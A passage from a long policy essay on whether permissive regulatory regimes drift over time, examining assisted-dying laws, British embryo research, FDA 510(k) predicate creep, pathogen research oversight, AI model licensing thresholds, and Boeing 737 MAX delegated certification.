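| Tasmania, March 2021 | 6 months (12), with exceptions | If the doctor finds it more suitable | Two periods of 48 hours | 1.2% |
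| South Australia, June 2021 | 6 months (12) | Only if the patient physically can't take it | 9 days | 1.0% |
| Queensland, September 2021 | 12 months | If the doctor finds it more suitable | 9 days | 1.6% |
| New South Wales, 2022 | 6 months (12) | At the doctor's discretion | 5 days | 1.2% (first seven months) |
| Australian Capital Territory, 2024 | No fixed period | Any patient may choose it | None | Began in November 2025 |

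The later laws are generally looser, although South Australia stayed close to Victoria and New South Wales was stricter than Queensland. Jones argues that the looser rules led to more deaths. The rules clearly changed how people died. Patients took the drug themselves in 84% of Victorian cases in the first year, but in only 7% of cases in New Zealand, where anyone could ask a clinician to give it. The evidence that looser rules increased the number of deaths is weaker. Victoria and South Australia had nearly the same rules on the points in the table, yet South Australia's first-year share was more than three times as high. Something other than these safeguards must explain most of that gap, perhaps doctors' and the public's greater familiarity with the practice by then.

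These eight laws are also separate regimes, and none of them had changed when Jones wrote in 2025. If Queensland's parliament chooses a longer time limit than Victoria's, it has not broken a promise. Pressure to loosen the older laws may come when the early adopters compare their laws with later ones. Victoria's review board recommended changes in 2024 to reduce "barriers to accessing the program", and campaigners wanted the older laws to match the newer ones. Jones complains that defenders of a safeguard now have to show what abuse it prevents, which is hard to do while the safeguard is working. Rizzo and Whitman's advice on burdens of proof suggests instead that those who want to remove a safeguard should have to show that it is useless.

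Dutch law has moved furthest without a parliamentary vote at each step. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed doctors to plead necessity, and Keown (2024), a legal scholar who opposes legalization, lists the later steps. The same court accepted purely mental suffering in 1994, Dutch courts accepted the ending of disabled newborns' lives in 1996, and the government announced in 2023 that it would allow euthanasia for children between one and twelve. The 2002 statute covered only patients who asked to die, but prosecutors did not pursue doctors who ended newborns' lives. Impact Ethics' *Euthanasia and Slippery Slopes* (2020) treats officials' decision not to enforce a new law within a year of its taking effect as evidence of a slope. The courts had accepted such cases six years before the law took effect, so the timing is less striking than it looks. Still, early defenders of the Dutch guidelines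 had said that the guidelines permitted euthanasia only on request. Going past that limit through court rulings and decisions not to prosecute comes closer to drift than anything in the Belgian or Australian record.

### Deaths without a request

The most serious charge against these regimes is that doctors also end the lives of patients who never asked to die, which would be abuse wherever the law requires a request. Lewis (2007), in *The Empirical Slippery Slope from Voluntary to Non-Voluntary Euthanasia*, argued that a critic would have to prove that the rate of such deaths rose after legalization and that legalization caused the rise. Counting the deaths is not enough, because doctors also end lives without a request in countries that kept the ban. It also helps to know whether the rate is higher than in those countries.

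The main evidence comes from surveys in which researchers sample death certificates and ask the doctor who signed each one, promising anonymity, what they did and what they intended. In the Netherlands, doctors had ended life without an explicit request in 0.8% of all deaths in 1990, 0.7% in both 1995 and 2001, 0.4% in 2005 and 0.2% in 2010. The figures show no rise, but they start six years after the Supreme Court's ruling, so nobody knows the rate before legalization. Keown had argued that the rate probably rose after 1984, because a practice with guidelines is harder to police than a banned one. The Canadian legal scholar Jocelyn Downie had taken the stable rate as a sign that there was no slippery slope. Lewis faults both arguments because neither conclusion follows without a figure from before legalization.

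Lewis saw Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, as the best hope of an answer because researchers there had run a survey in 1998, four years before the law. It found that doctors had ended life without an explicit request in 3.2% of deaths. The figure was 1.5% in 2001, 1.8% in 2007 and 1.7% in 2013. The rate after legalization was about half that of 1998, but the whole fall took place before the law existed. The Flemish figures therefore count against the claim that legalization made such deaths more common, but don't support the claim that it made them rarer.

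Chao and colleagues estimated that between 1990 and 2010, deaths from lethal drugs given without a request fell by 0.65 percentage points, while deaths after doctors gave opiates that might shorten life rose by about 15 points and deaths after sedatives rose by almost 7. The surveys do not cleanly separate doctors who wanted only to relieve pain from those who also wanted to hasten death. Some doctors may have switched from plainly lethal drugs to ones that are easier to defend, or they may have become better at treating pain. The 1990 cases without a request may also look worse than they were. According to Dutch research that Lewis cites, doctors had used only morphine or a similar drug in 65% of them, and more than half of the patients had earlier discussed euthanasia or expressed a wish for it.

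The surveys include cases that no register contains, but they depend on doctors being willing to answer. In the 22 surveys that Chao and colleagues could compare, response rates ranged from 40% to 84%. Doctors who had ended a life against the rules might be the least likely to reply. The surveys also record the doctor's intention, which can't show whether the patient felt pressure from family.

### What the two sides are counting

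Keown (1995), in *Euthanasia in the Netherlands*, divided the slippery slope argument into a logical and a practical one. According to the logical argument, doctors grant a request for euthanasia only if they judge that death would benefit the patient, and they could make the same judgment about a patient who cannot ask. If death is a benefit, it seems unfair to deny it to a newborn in the same condition. Keown restated the argument in *The Logical Link Between Voluntary and Non-Voluntary Euthanasia* (2022).

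Lillehammer (2003), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Logical Slippery Slope Argument*, replied that this rests on a logical confusion or a misunderstanding of the value of autonomy. A defender of voluntary euthanasia can hold that ending a life requires both a request and a benefit, so the benefit alone does not justify it. *Is there a logical slippery slope from voluntary to non-voluntary euthanasia?* answers Lillehammer by appealing to general principles of medical decision-making. Doctors normally give patients who cannot consent whatever treatment is in their interest, so anyone who treats euthanasia as ordinary medicine will struggle to explain why it should be withheld from them. That seems right, but a defender can still deny that euthanasia is ordinary medicine, as most of these laws do by attaching conditions that no other treatment has.

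Even a sound logical argument would only predict which demand comes next, not whether it will be granted. Dutch courts accepted euthanasia for newborns. Belgium's parliament extended euthanasia to minors in 2014 but still required them to understand the request and make it themselves. Oregon has made neither change.

Keown's practical argument is that safeguards fail even where the line is clear in principle, because nobody can draft or enforce them well enough. He asked a leading Dutch practitioner about a patient who wanted to die because his relatives were impatient for their inheritance, and the doctor said that in the end he would probably not rule out euthanasia. Keown argues that the words "entirely free and voluntary" did not restrain doctors much if an expert could read them so loosely.

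Keown also disputed the official count. The Dutch government's researchers found 2,700 cases of euthanasia and assisted suicide in 1990, while he found 10,558 in the same survey. The researchers defined euthanasia as an act at the patient's request, but Keown defined it as any intentional shortening of life, by act or omission. He therefore added 1,000 deaths by drugs without an explicit request, 1,350 in which doctors raised the dose of painkillers with the explicit purpose of shortening life, and 5,508 in which they withheld or withdrew treatment for that purpose. The last group makes up more than half of his total. Both counts cover a single year, so neither can show a trend.

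Downie (2000) argues in *The Contested Lessons of Euthanasia in the Netherlands* that the Dutch record is a reason for caution but not for a ban. She recommends a permissive regime with barriers against slippage and ways to detect and correct it. Her proposal depends on detection, and the Dutch record on detection is mixed. The death-certificate surveys are a good instrument that does not rely on official reports, and few regulators of dangerous activities have one. But a survey every five years or so can't identify the doctor who broke the rules, and the commission can do so only if the doctor sends in the form.

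Deliens (2025), in *Assisted Dying and the Slippery Slope Argument*, claims that there is "no empirical evidence" for the slope, which he defines as an inevitable and undesirable expansion of life-ending acts, for example toward vulnerable people who cannot defend themselves. He cites the Belgian figures on psychiatric cases, and research showing that university graduates request euthanasia most often and that doctors grant fewer requests from people over 80. He also cites a comparison of 184,695 assisted deaths in 20 jurisdictions, which found that the relative rates for different diseases were much the same whatever the local rules. This is good evidence that illness drives most requests, but it does not show whether legislatures have loosened their rules, and several have. Because his definition requires the expansion to be inevitable, it would also exclude a slope that occurred in only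 half of all countries.

Much of the disagreement would shrink if each side said which outcome it was measuring. Jones's list of missing safeguards measures widening and weakening, Wels and Hamarat measure growth and the mix of patients, and the death-certificate surveys measure abuse. Canadian and Irish judges have disagreed in a similar way. Keown recounts that a Canadian trial judge found that careful safeguards could largely avoid the risks of legalization, and that three Irish judges later rejected that finding, partly because of how many Dutch and Belgian patients had died without an explicit request. The Irish judges were looking at how common such deaths were, but a slippery slope would mean that they became more common after legalization, and in Flanders they were more common before the law.

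### Embryo research in Britain

British embryo research is a second test of whether permission widens, this time for a technology with a numerical limit set by Parliament. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a license from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). A research license covers one project for up to three years. The project must serve a purpose listed in the law, and the HFEA must be satisfied that the project cannot be done without embryos.

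No license can allow anyone to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed this limit in 1984. At about that age, the embryo forms the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will develop, and it can no longer split into twins. The limit therefore had a biological basis, although the committee could have defended other dates.

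Parliament has several times widened what researchers and clinics may do. The 1990 Act allowed research for five purposes, mostly to do with infertility, miscarriage and inherited disease. It let ministers propose new purposes, but only for research into disease or the development of embryos, and only with the approval of both houses. In 2001 Parliament added research into serious diseases in general, which opened the way to work on stem cells. The House of Commons had approved the change by 366 votes to 174. In 2008 Parliament allowed embryos that combine human and animal material, after the Commons had rejected a ban by 336 to 176. In 2015 it allowed clinics to use a donor's healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, to prevent inherited disease. The Commons approved that by 382 to 128.

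Some changes came without a vote in Parliament. In January 2008 the HFEA licensed two teams to create human-animal embryos, months before Parliament decided whether to allow them. In 2016 it licensed a London team to edit the genes of embryos, because the project served a purpose the Act already allowed. Parliament also tightened the law. In 2001 it banned reproductive cloning within weeks of a judge's ruling that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, a ruling that higher courts later overturned. The 14-day limit stayed in place throughout.

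By the definition used here, a single open vote to admit a new category is not drift. A long series of such votes is harder to classify. Someone who supported the 1990 Act to help infertile couples might have rejected human-animal embryos, and each vote took place in a country that already had laboratories, careers and patients' hopes invested in the research. Volokh's example of three groups of voters shows how a series of fair votes can produce a result most people did not want, so a majority vote does not prove that the founders' limit was rejected on its merits.

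A better question is whether legislators could still realistically have refused. In Britain they apparently could, since they banned reproductive cloning in the same year that they allowed stem cell research, and kept the 14-day limit when they revised the whole Act in 2008. This looks like democratic revision. Canada's Parliament had less freedom in 2021 because a court had already struck down the old rule in Quebec. Dutch courts and prosecutors settled the practice for newborns without a prior vote by legislators. Open votes also let opponents know when a decision will be made, so they can organize against it.

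The 14-day limit has lasted a long time, but for its first 25 years it hardly restricted researchers, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Pressure to relax it soon followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many countries follow, removed research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work. Late in 2024 the HFEA recommended a limit of 28 days. As in Victoria, the body that oversees the rule asked to loosen it, perhaps because a regulator regularly meets the people a limit frustrates and seldom sees the harm it prevents.

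Extending the limit to 28 days would require an act of Parliament. None has passed, so the limit in 2026 is still 14 days. Supporters also have a reason for choosing 28 days, which is that researchers can study later stages in tissue women donate after abortions, but the third and fourth weeks of development are almost impossible to observe. This would give Parliament a reason to stop at 28 days, unless someone later finds an equally good reason to go further. Meanwhile, some scientists have turned to embryo-like structures grown from stem cells. The Act does not clearly cover these, and British researchers have worked with them under a voluntary code since 2024.

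## Where the boundary of a license is drawn: medical devices and pathogen research

When British researchers turned to embryo-like structures, the license no longer clearly covered their work, though Parliament had not widened it and nobody had broken its terms. An activity can also stay inside a regime but avoid its strictest review, if officials approve each new product because it resembles an earlier one. American regulators have approved medical devices this way for decades. American oversight of dangerous pathogen research depends heavily on a definition, because only projects that meet it get the full review.

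### Approval by comparison

In 1976 Congress divided medical devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in class I, powered wheelchairs in class II and implantable pacemakers in class III. Most class III devices need premarket approval, which works much like drug approval and usually requires a clinical trial. Most class II devices take a shorter route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer has to show only that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate.

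The FDA's draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) sets out the steps. The manufacturer names a predicate and notifies the agency at least 90 days before it starts selling the device. Reviewers check that the two devices have the same intended use, then compare their technology. A device with different technology can still pass if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. Once the FDA clears the device, other manufacturers can use it as a predicate.

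A 510(k) review is much faster than full approval. In fiscal 2006, the average 510(k) review took 54 days and the average premarket approval took 283, according to *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010), a critique from the consumer group Public Citizen. Only 10–15% of 510(k) submissions contained any clinical data. Nearly all devices that go through one of the two routes use 510(k). Between 2008 and 2017, the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year through 510(k) and gave 31 full approval.

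A cleared device can serve as the predicate for a later one, so small differences can add up over several generations. Hines and colleagues call this predicate creep and give the example of the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test, which the FDA cleared in 2008. The test compares gene activity in a tumor of unknown origin with the patterns of 15 common cancers. Its predicate was software from 2005 that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders by matching blood results to a database. The predicate for that software was a 1995 kit that screened for illegal drugs. All three used a computer program to compare a sample with stored data, so each claim of similarity had some basis. But a kit's success at detecting drugs is not evidence that another product can tell lung cancer from breast cancer.

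The chain does not prove that the cancer test was bad, since the FDA can ask for performance data at any step. Hines and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate faults, so the cases cannot show how common creep is. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) looked for creep in the ancestry of a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si. They found 50 devices from 15 product categories, including those for operating tables and surgical sponges. A manufacturer can also combine features from several predicates. The DePuy ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, took three features from different devices and reached the market without a clinical trial of the combination. DePuy later had to recall it because it shed particles.

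Officials can also stretch the wording of the test. A company called ReGen tested an implant to replace damaged knee cartilage in a two-year trial, which showed no benefit on any of its three main clinical measures. ReGen then applied through 510(k), describing the implant as a surgical mesh like those used for hernias. The FDA refused twice, then cleared the implant on the third attempt, in 2008. A later FDA report, cited by Hines and colleagues, found that the agency had given in to intense pressure from the company and its supporters in Congress. The FDA announced in October 2010 that it should not have cleared the device and formally withdrew the clearance in 2011. In 2014, six years after the clearance, a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA had used the wrong procedure to withdraw it.

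### Whether the chains make devices less safe

Surgical meshes show how long a chain of predicates can get. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traces the predicates of all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. It identifies 400 earlier devices, 97% of which descended from six meshes that were on sale before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to prove safety or effectiveness. One of the six, Mersilene, had 183 descendants. A typical new mesh cited a predicate four or five years old, but its ancestry went back about seven generations. Of the 74 new meshes with usable records, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials.

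A new mesh descended from a recalled one may not share its flaw, because the manufacturer may have copied a different feature or fixed the problem. A better test is whether devices with recalled predicates are recalled more often themselves. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) examined 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 11.4% were later recalled. For the fewer than 1% of devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls, the probability of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher than for devices whose predicates had none. A companion study, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), considered only Class I recalls, the most serious kind. Devices whose predicates had such a recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one too.

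According to the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, the FDA replied that there had been fewer than 150 of these recalls in five years, against more than 120,000 devices that had come through the route. An expert quoted by RAPS (2023), a professional society for regulatory staff, objected that a recall may result from a later change to a sound product, which nobody could have foreseen when the next device cited it. Some of the link may also reflect the type of product. New infusion pumps cite older ones, and if pumps often fail, both will have recalls even if the new pump inherits no fault. These are good reasons not to treat the figure of 6.4 as a measure of the harm done by bad predicates. A recall is still a warning sign that is easy to check, yet manufacturers don't have to tell the FDA when a predicate has one under way,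 according to the University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that fully approved devices were more likely to be recalled than devices cleared by comparison through 510(k), which is some evidence that approval by comparison is not the main source of danger. The study followed 28,246 510(k) devices and 310 fully approved ones, and allowed for how long each had been on the market. At any given time, a fully approved device was 2.74 times as likely to have its first recall. For Class I recalls, this hazard ratio was 7.30. After nine years, the estimated chance of a recall was 32% for fully approved devices and about 13% for 510(k) devices. Several earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion, partly because they counted recalls without allowing for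 the far larger number of 510(k) devices on sale.

This result does not show that full approval is useless, because the two groups of devices differ. The FDA reserves full approval mostly for class III devices, which can kill a patient when they fail, while the 510(k) group includes many simpler products. Researchers also study fully approved devices more after they go on sale, so they are more likely to find faults. To isolate the effect of the review, they would need to compare similar devices that went through different routes. The result does rule out the argument that 510(k) devices must be badly reviewed because they account for 97% of recalls, since they also account for 99% of devices.

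### Attempts at repair

Congress tried to close one gap in 1990. Some high-risk devices from before 1976 had stayed on the short route while the FDA decided what to do with them, and newer devices could use them as predicates. Congress gave the agency until December 1996 to move each type to a lower class or require full approval. Hines and colleagues followed the 135 types on the FDA's list. The agency had finished 38% by the deadline, and 22 types were still waiting in 2009. Staff were scarce and new devices kept arriving, so the law had little effect for years.

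In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, recommended replacing the 510(k) route, but it was not replaced. In 2018 the FDA considered publishing the names of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, to push manufacturers toward newer ones. It dropped the idea after public comments, partly because an older implant may have a long record of safe use. Everhart and colleagues found that devices citing newer predicates were recalled slightly more often, which supports the FDA's decision because the plan might have made matters worse.

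The agency's 2023 draft instead recommended choosing predicates that had been tested by well-established methods and had no unexplained injuries, unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. These criteria are sensible but not binding. By law, a device stops being a valid predicate only if the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded, and most recalls are voluntary. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the document as "under construction". RAPS (2025) reported in December that device makers and their lobby group were asking the agency to withdraw three draft guidances on 510(k).

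One narrower reform had a large effect. After thousands of complaints about mesh used to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs slip out of place, the FDA moved in 2014 to put these products in class III. Manufacturers then had to prove that the mesh was safe and effective. In April 2019 the agency ordered the last two companies selling mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse to stop selling it, because their evidence did not show that the benefits outweighed the risks. This comes close to the comparison missing from the recall studies, because the same kind of product passed one review and failed the other. It suggests that the chain let through a product that a direct test would have stopped. But the order covered only a small part of the mesh market, and it came after many women had been injured.

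Comparing new devices with older ones is probably hard to avoid, because an agency that grants 31 full approvals a year would need far more staff to give the same scrutiny to another 2,800 devices. But Congress could limit the chains of comparisons, which can now grow to any length, by forbidding the use of recalled predicates or requiring a fresh test after a set number of generations. It has tried neither, so the persistence of predicate creep is weak evidence that nobody can stop it.

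### Medical devices that use AI

The FDA now clears most medical AI through the 510(k) route. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the 168 devices that the agency authorized in 2024, 159 of them through 510(k). Their applications cited 141 different primary predicates, and about a third of these (50) did not use AI. An AI program that reads scans may therefore have been cleared because it resembled conventional software. The true share of predicates without AI may be somewhat lower, because the researchers relied on the FDA's list of AI devices, which the agency compiles mainly by searching product summaries for AI-related terms and which may miss some devices.

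The FDA's public summaries of these devices have large gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 691 devices authorized up to July 2023. Almost half of the summaries did not mention the study design, and only three included patient outcomes. The share of devices with published safety assessments fell from 37% before 2021 to 13% afterward, although companies became more likely to publish their data and to check for bias. The FDA may have seen evidence that the summaries omit, but outsiders cannot check a device's comparison with a predicate if they don't know what the predicate's developers tested. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reported that, of more than 1,300 devices, again only three had been evaluated for patient outcomes.

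In October 2025, the radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt several types of AI from 510(k) review, under certain conditions, for manufacturers that already had a clearance for a similar product. The FDA refused in April 2026. Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency said one clearance does not show that a manufacturer can develop the next product well. Over several years, it had put every submission in one product category on hold, for reasons including faulty testing or poor results, and many of those manufacturers had earlier clearances. More than 45 people and organizations had commented on the petition, and most opposed it.

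The refusal shows that a regulator can stop a chain when somebody asks openly for the next step, but it did not settle the agency's general direction. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper inviting views on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The following month, Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reported that the government was letting medical AI reach patients first, with proof of safety to come later. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI.

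### Which pathogen experiments count as dangerous

Some laboratories alter viruses to learn how pandemics might begin, and an accident with an altered virus could cause a pandemic. The United States controls most of this work through conditions on federal research grants. These conditions work much like a license for scientists who depend on federal money, but they do not bind privately funded laboratories.

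In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air among mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH later let ten of them continue as exceptions.

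A permanent framework replaced the pause in December 2017. It required a committee at the health department to review any project expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". The term meant a pathogen whose transmissibility or virulence had been enhanced, and which was likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Disease surveillance and vaccine development were exempt. The NIH screened proposals and decided which to send to the committee. By early 2023, the committee had reviewed three projects.

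The number may be so small because very few scientists proposed such experiments, or because the NIH read the definition narrowly. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the framework did not explain what it meant to "reasonably anticipate" a dangerous result. That left much to the judgment of the agency that wanted to fund the research.

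The health department's inspector general examined one disputed case that same month. The NIH had given a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. In 2016 the NIH asked whether the planned experiments fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they did not, and proposed to stop work and notify the NIH if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. The NIH agreed, made this a condition of the grant and later decided that the work did not need the committee's review either. The inspector general found that the NIH had missed opportunities to oversee the research, and that EcoHealth had submitted one progress report nearly two years late. The NIH has said that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have been its source.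 The case still reflects poorly on the arrangement, because EcoHealth helped write the test that kept its work outside full review and was then responsible for reporting the result.

The choice of comparison can matter as much for a virus as for a device. In 2022 scientists at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. The resulting virus killed 80% of infected mice, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all. The university argued that the experiment had not made the virus more dangerous, which is true compared with the original strain but not with Omicron. It also said it had not needed the NIH's permission because federal money had not directly paid for the experiment.

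In 2023 an advisory board recommended a broader definition and an end to the blanket exemptions. The Biden administration adopted a wider policy in May 2024, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime and ended it in countries such as China and Iran. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal grants for up to five years. The order's definition covers research with any of seven kinds of result, including making an agent resistant to treatment or able to infect new species, if the consequences for society could be significant.

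The new definition may instead be too broad. In the summer of 2025 the NIH identified about 40 projects that might fall under it, including some on tuberculosis, which few people had in mind when they worried about engineered pandemics. Officials missed the September deadline for a permanent policy, and laboratories were still waiting for one at the start of 2026. Over twelve years, American oversight had gone from a pause to a narrow review and back to a pause. It did not steadily become more permissive, although almost no project reached the review committee during the years of narrow review.

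### How an AI developer could stay outside the line

Laws on advanced AI have mostly drawn the line by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a 2025 California law sets the threshold at 10^26. Neither law creates a license, but a license could use the same measure. A regulator can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, without predicting what the model will be able to do.

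A model's danger does not depend only on the computing power used to train it. Developers find more efficient methods, and they can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, a less capable model. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model may acquire much of the large one's skill and, if the license counts only the small model's own training, stay below the threshold. Some companies would do these things anyway to save money, so a model may end up outside the license even if its developer never intended to evade it.

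Models that a company uses only internally raise the same problem as a virus that never leaves the laboratory. A license for release does not cover them, even if they write the company's software or help design its next model. The current American framework has the same gap because it concerns cooperation with the government before release. The California law goes a little further by requiring large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

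Small updates could turn an approved model into a different one. The FDA requires a new 510(k) when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, as the National Academies explained in a 2011 review, but someone first has to judge what is significant. Changes can also accumulate after full approval. Dubin and colleagues cite studies in which fully approved devices had medians of 6.5 to 50 supplements each, enough in some cases to make an essentially new device. For medical AI, the agency now lets a manufacturer submit a plan of future changes for approval in advance, but only 28 of the 168 devices that Almarie and colleagues studied had one.

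A fixed baseline would help here. Suppose a developer may update its model without a new review as long as each update raises the score on a test of dangerous skills by no more than 4%. After ten updates, the score could be 48% higher. If the limit is instead 10% above the score of the model the regulator originally tested, a third 4% increase would exceed it. The baseline has to be a properly tested model, because the surgical meshes could also be traced back to fixed earlier devices, and nobody had shown that those were safe. The regulator should also replace the baseline occasionally as tests improve, and set the new limit openly, based on what the public can tolerate. If it just adopts the latest model's score, small increases can accumulate as before.

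Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are harder to license. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies may submit closed models to the US government for review, but the framework expressly places no restrictions on open models once they are released. This leaves out some of the most advanced Chinese systems, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. If a compulsory license copied this exception, a developer could avoid a burdensome review by publishing its model's weights. Extending the license to open models would cover the first release by a domestic company. It would do much less about foreign releases or the thousands of people who might modify their own copies, and a baseline is of little use when no license holder has to report changes.

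Defining the licensed product by what it can do would cover distilled and efficiently trained models, since a small model that can help someone make a weapon would need the same license as a large one. But the 2017 pathogen framework also defined its subject by capability, and only three projects reached its committee in about five years. The funding agency had to predict the result of each experiment, and it had reasons to predict a mild one. An AI developer deciding whether its model is dangerous enough to need a license would have stronger reasons. A safer arrangement would require developers to register and submit models for testing above a low threshold of computing power, and use the results to decide what safeguards each model needs. The regulator should also be able to require a review of a model below the threshold. This would still miss some small models and most foreign ones, but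 a developer could no longer avoid review just by predicting that its model would be harmless.

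## License holders who check themselves: aircraft, banks and hired auditors

Many industries have arrangements like the one that required EcoHealth to report on its own viruses. Regulators leave much of the checking to the license holder or to an auditor it pays, partly because the people who best understand a new aircraft or a bank's loans mostly work for the company, which can usually pay them more than a government can. Legislators also prefer that the industry bear the cost, and companies earn nothing from a finished product while it waits for a government engineer to check it.

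This arrangement can hide a decline in standards. Outsiders can see an agency cut its own inspections, because its budget or schedule changes. But when the license holder does the checking, the work can get worse while the law, the forms and the number of checks stay the same, and the agency still receives passing results. The checker also has a reason to be lenient, because an employee who reports a fault delays the employer's product and an auditor who reports one may lose the client.

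### Boeing employees who act for the government

A new aircraft design can't enter service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that it meets the safety rules. The law lets the agency delegate much of this work to selected employees of the manufacturer, called authorized representatives. The company pays them, but they judge on the FAA's behalf whether a design complies. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years. In 2005 it created a broader program that let companies do more kinds of work and reduced the agency's role in choosing the representatives. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety.

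The fullest account of how this worked at Boeing is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX (about a third) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%) under the same program, without any vote in Congress. Some increase may be normal as an agency gets to know a design, but several investigations concluded that the FAA had delegated work it should have kept.

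The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, to supervise about 1,500 representatives. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that the agency's checks on delegated work often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure".

### How the flight-control software passed

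Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, it added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between it and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty reading could activate it.

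People at Boeing noticed the danger several times. In 2012 a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, although federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that the representatives who knew of the simulator result told the FAA. The concerns raised in 2016 did not reach the agency.

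Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA examined MCAS. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, calling MCAS a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact", so employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and a representative agreed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

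That crash happened in October 2018. A faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft fell into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

The representatives often broke no rule by staying silent, because the FAA did not require them to pass on everything they learned about safety. Congress or the agency could correct that, but it would be harder to remove the conflict between a representative's duty to the government and the interests of an employer racing to catch up with Airbus. Still, American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while flying more than ten million flights a year in aircraft that manufacturers had largely certified themselves. That record is evidence against banning delegation, although the committee believed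 it also made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

### Whether the aviation repairs held

Congress reformed the system in December 2020. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary* (2020), the FAA may no longer let a manufacturer certify a critical design feature until the agency has validated the assumptions about how people will respond to it, which addresses the ten-second problem. Since 2022 the FAA has also had to approve each new representative individually. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the law made it illegal to put undue pressure on representatives. It also repealed provisions of a 2018 law, passed in the month of the Lion Air crash, that had told the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

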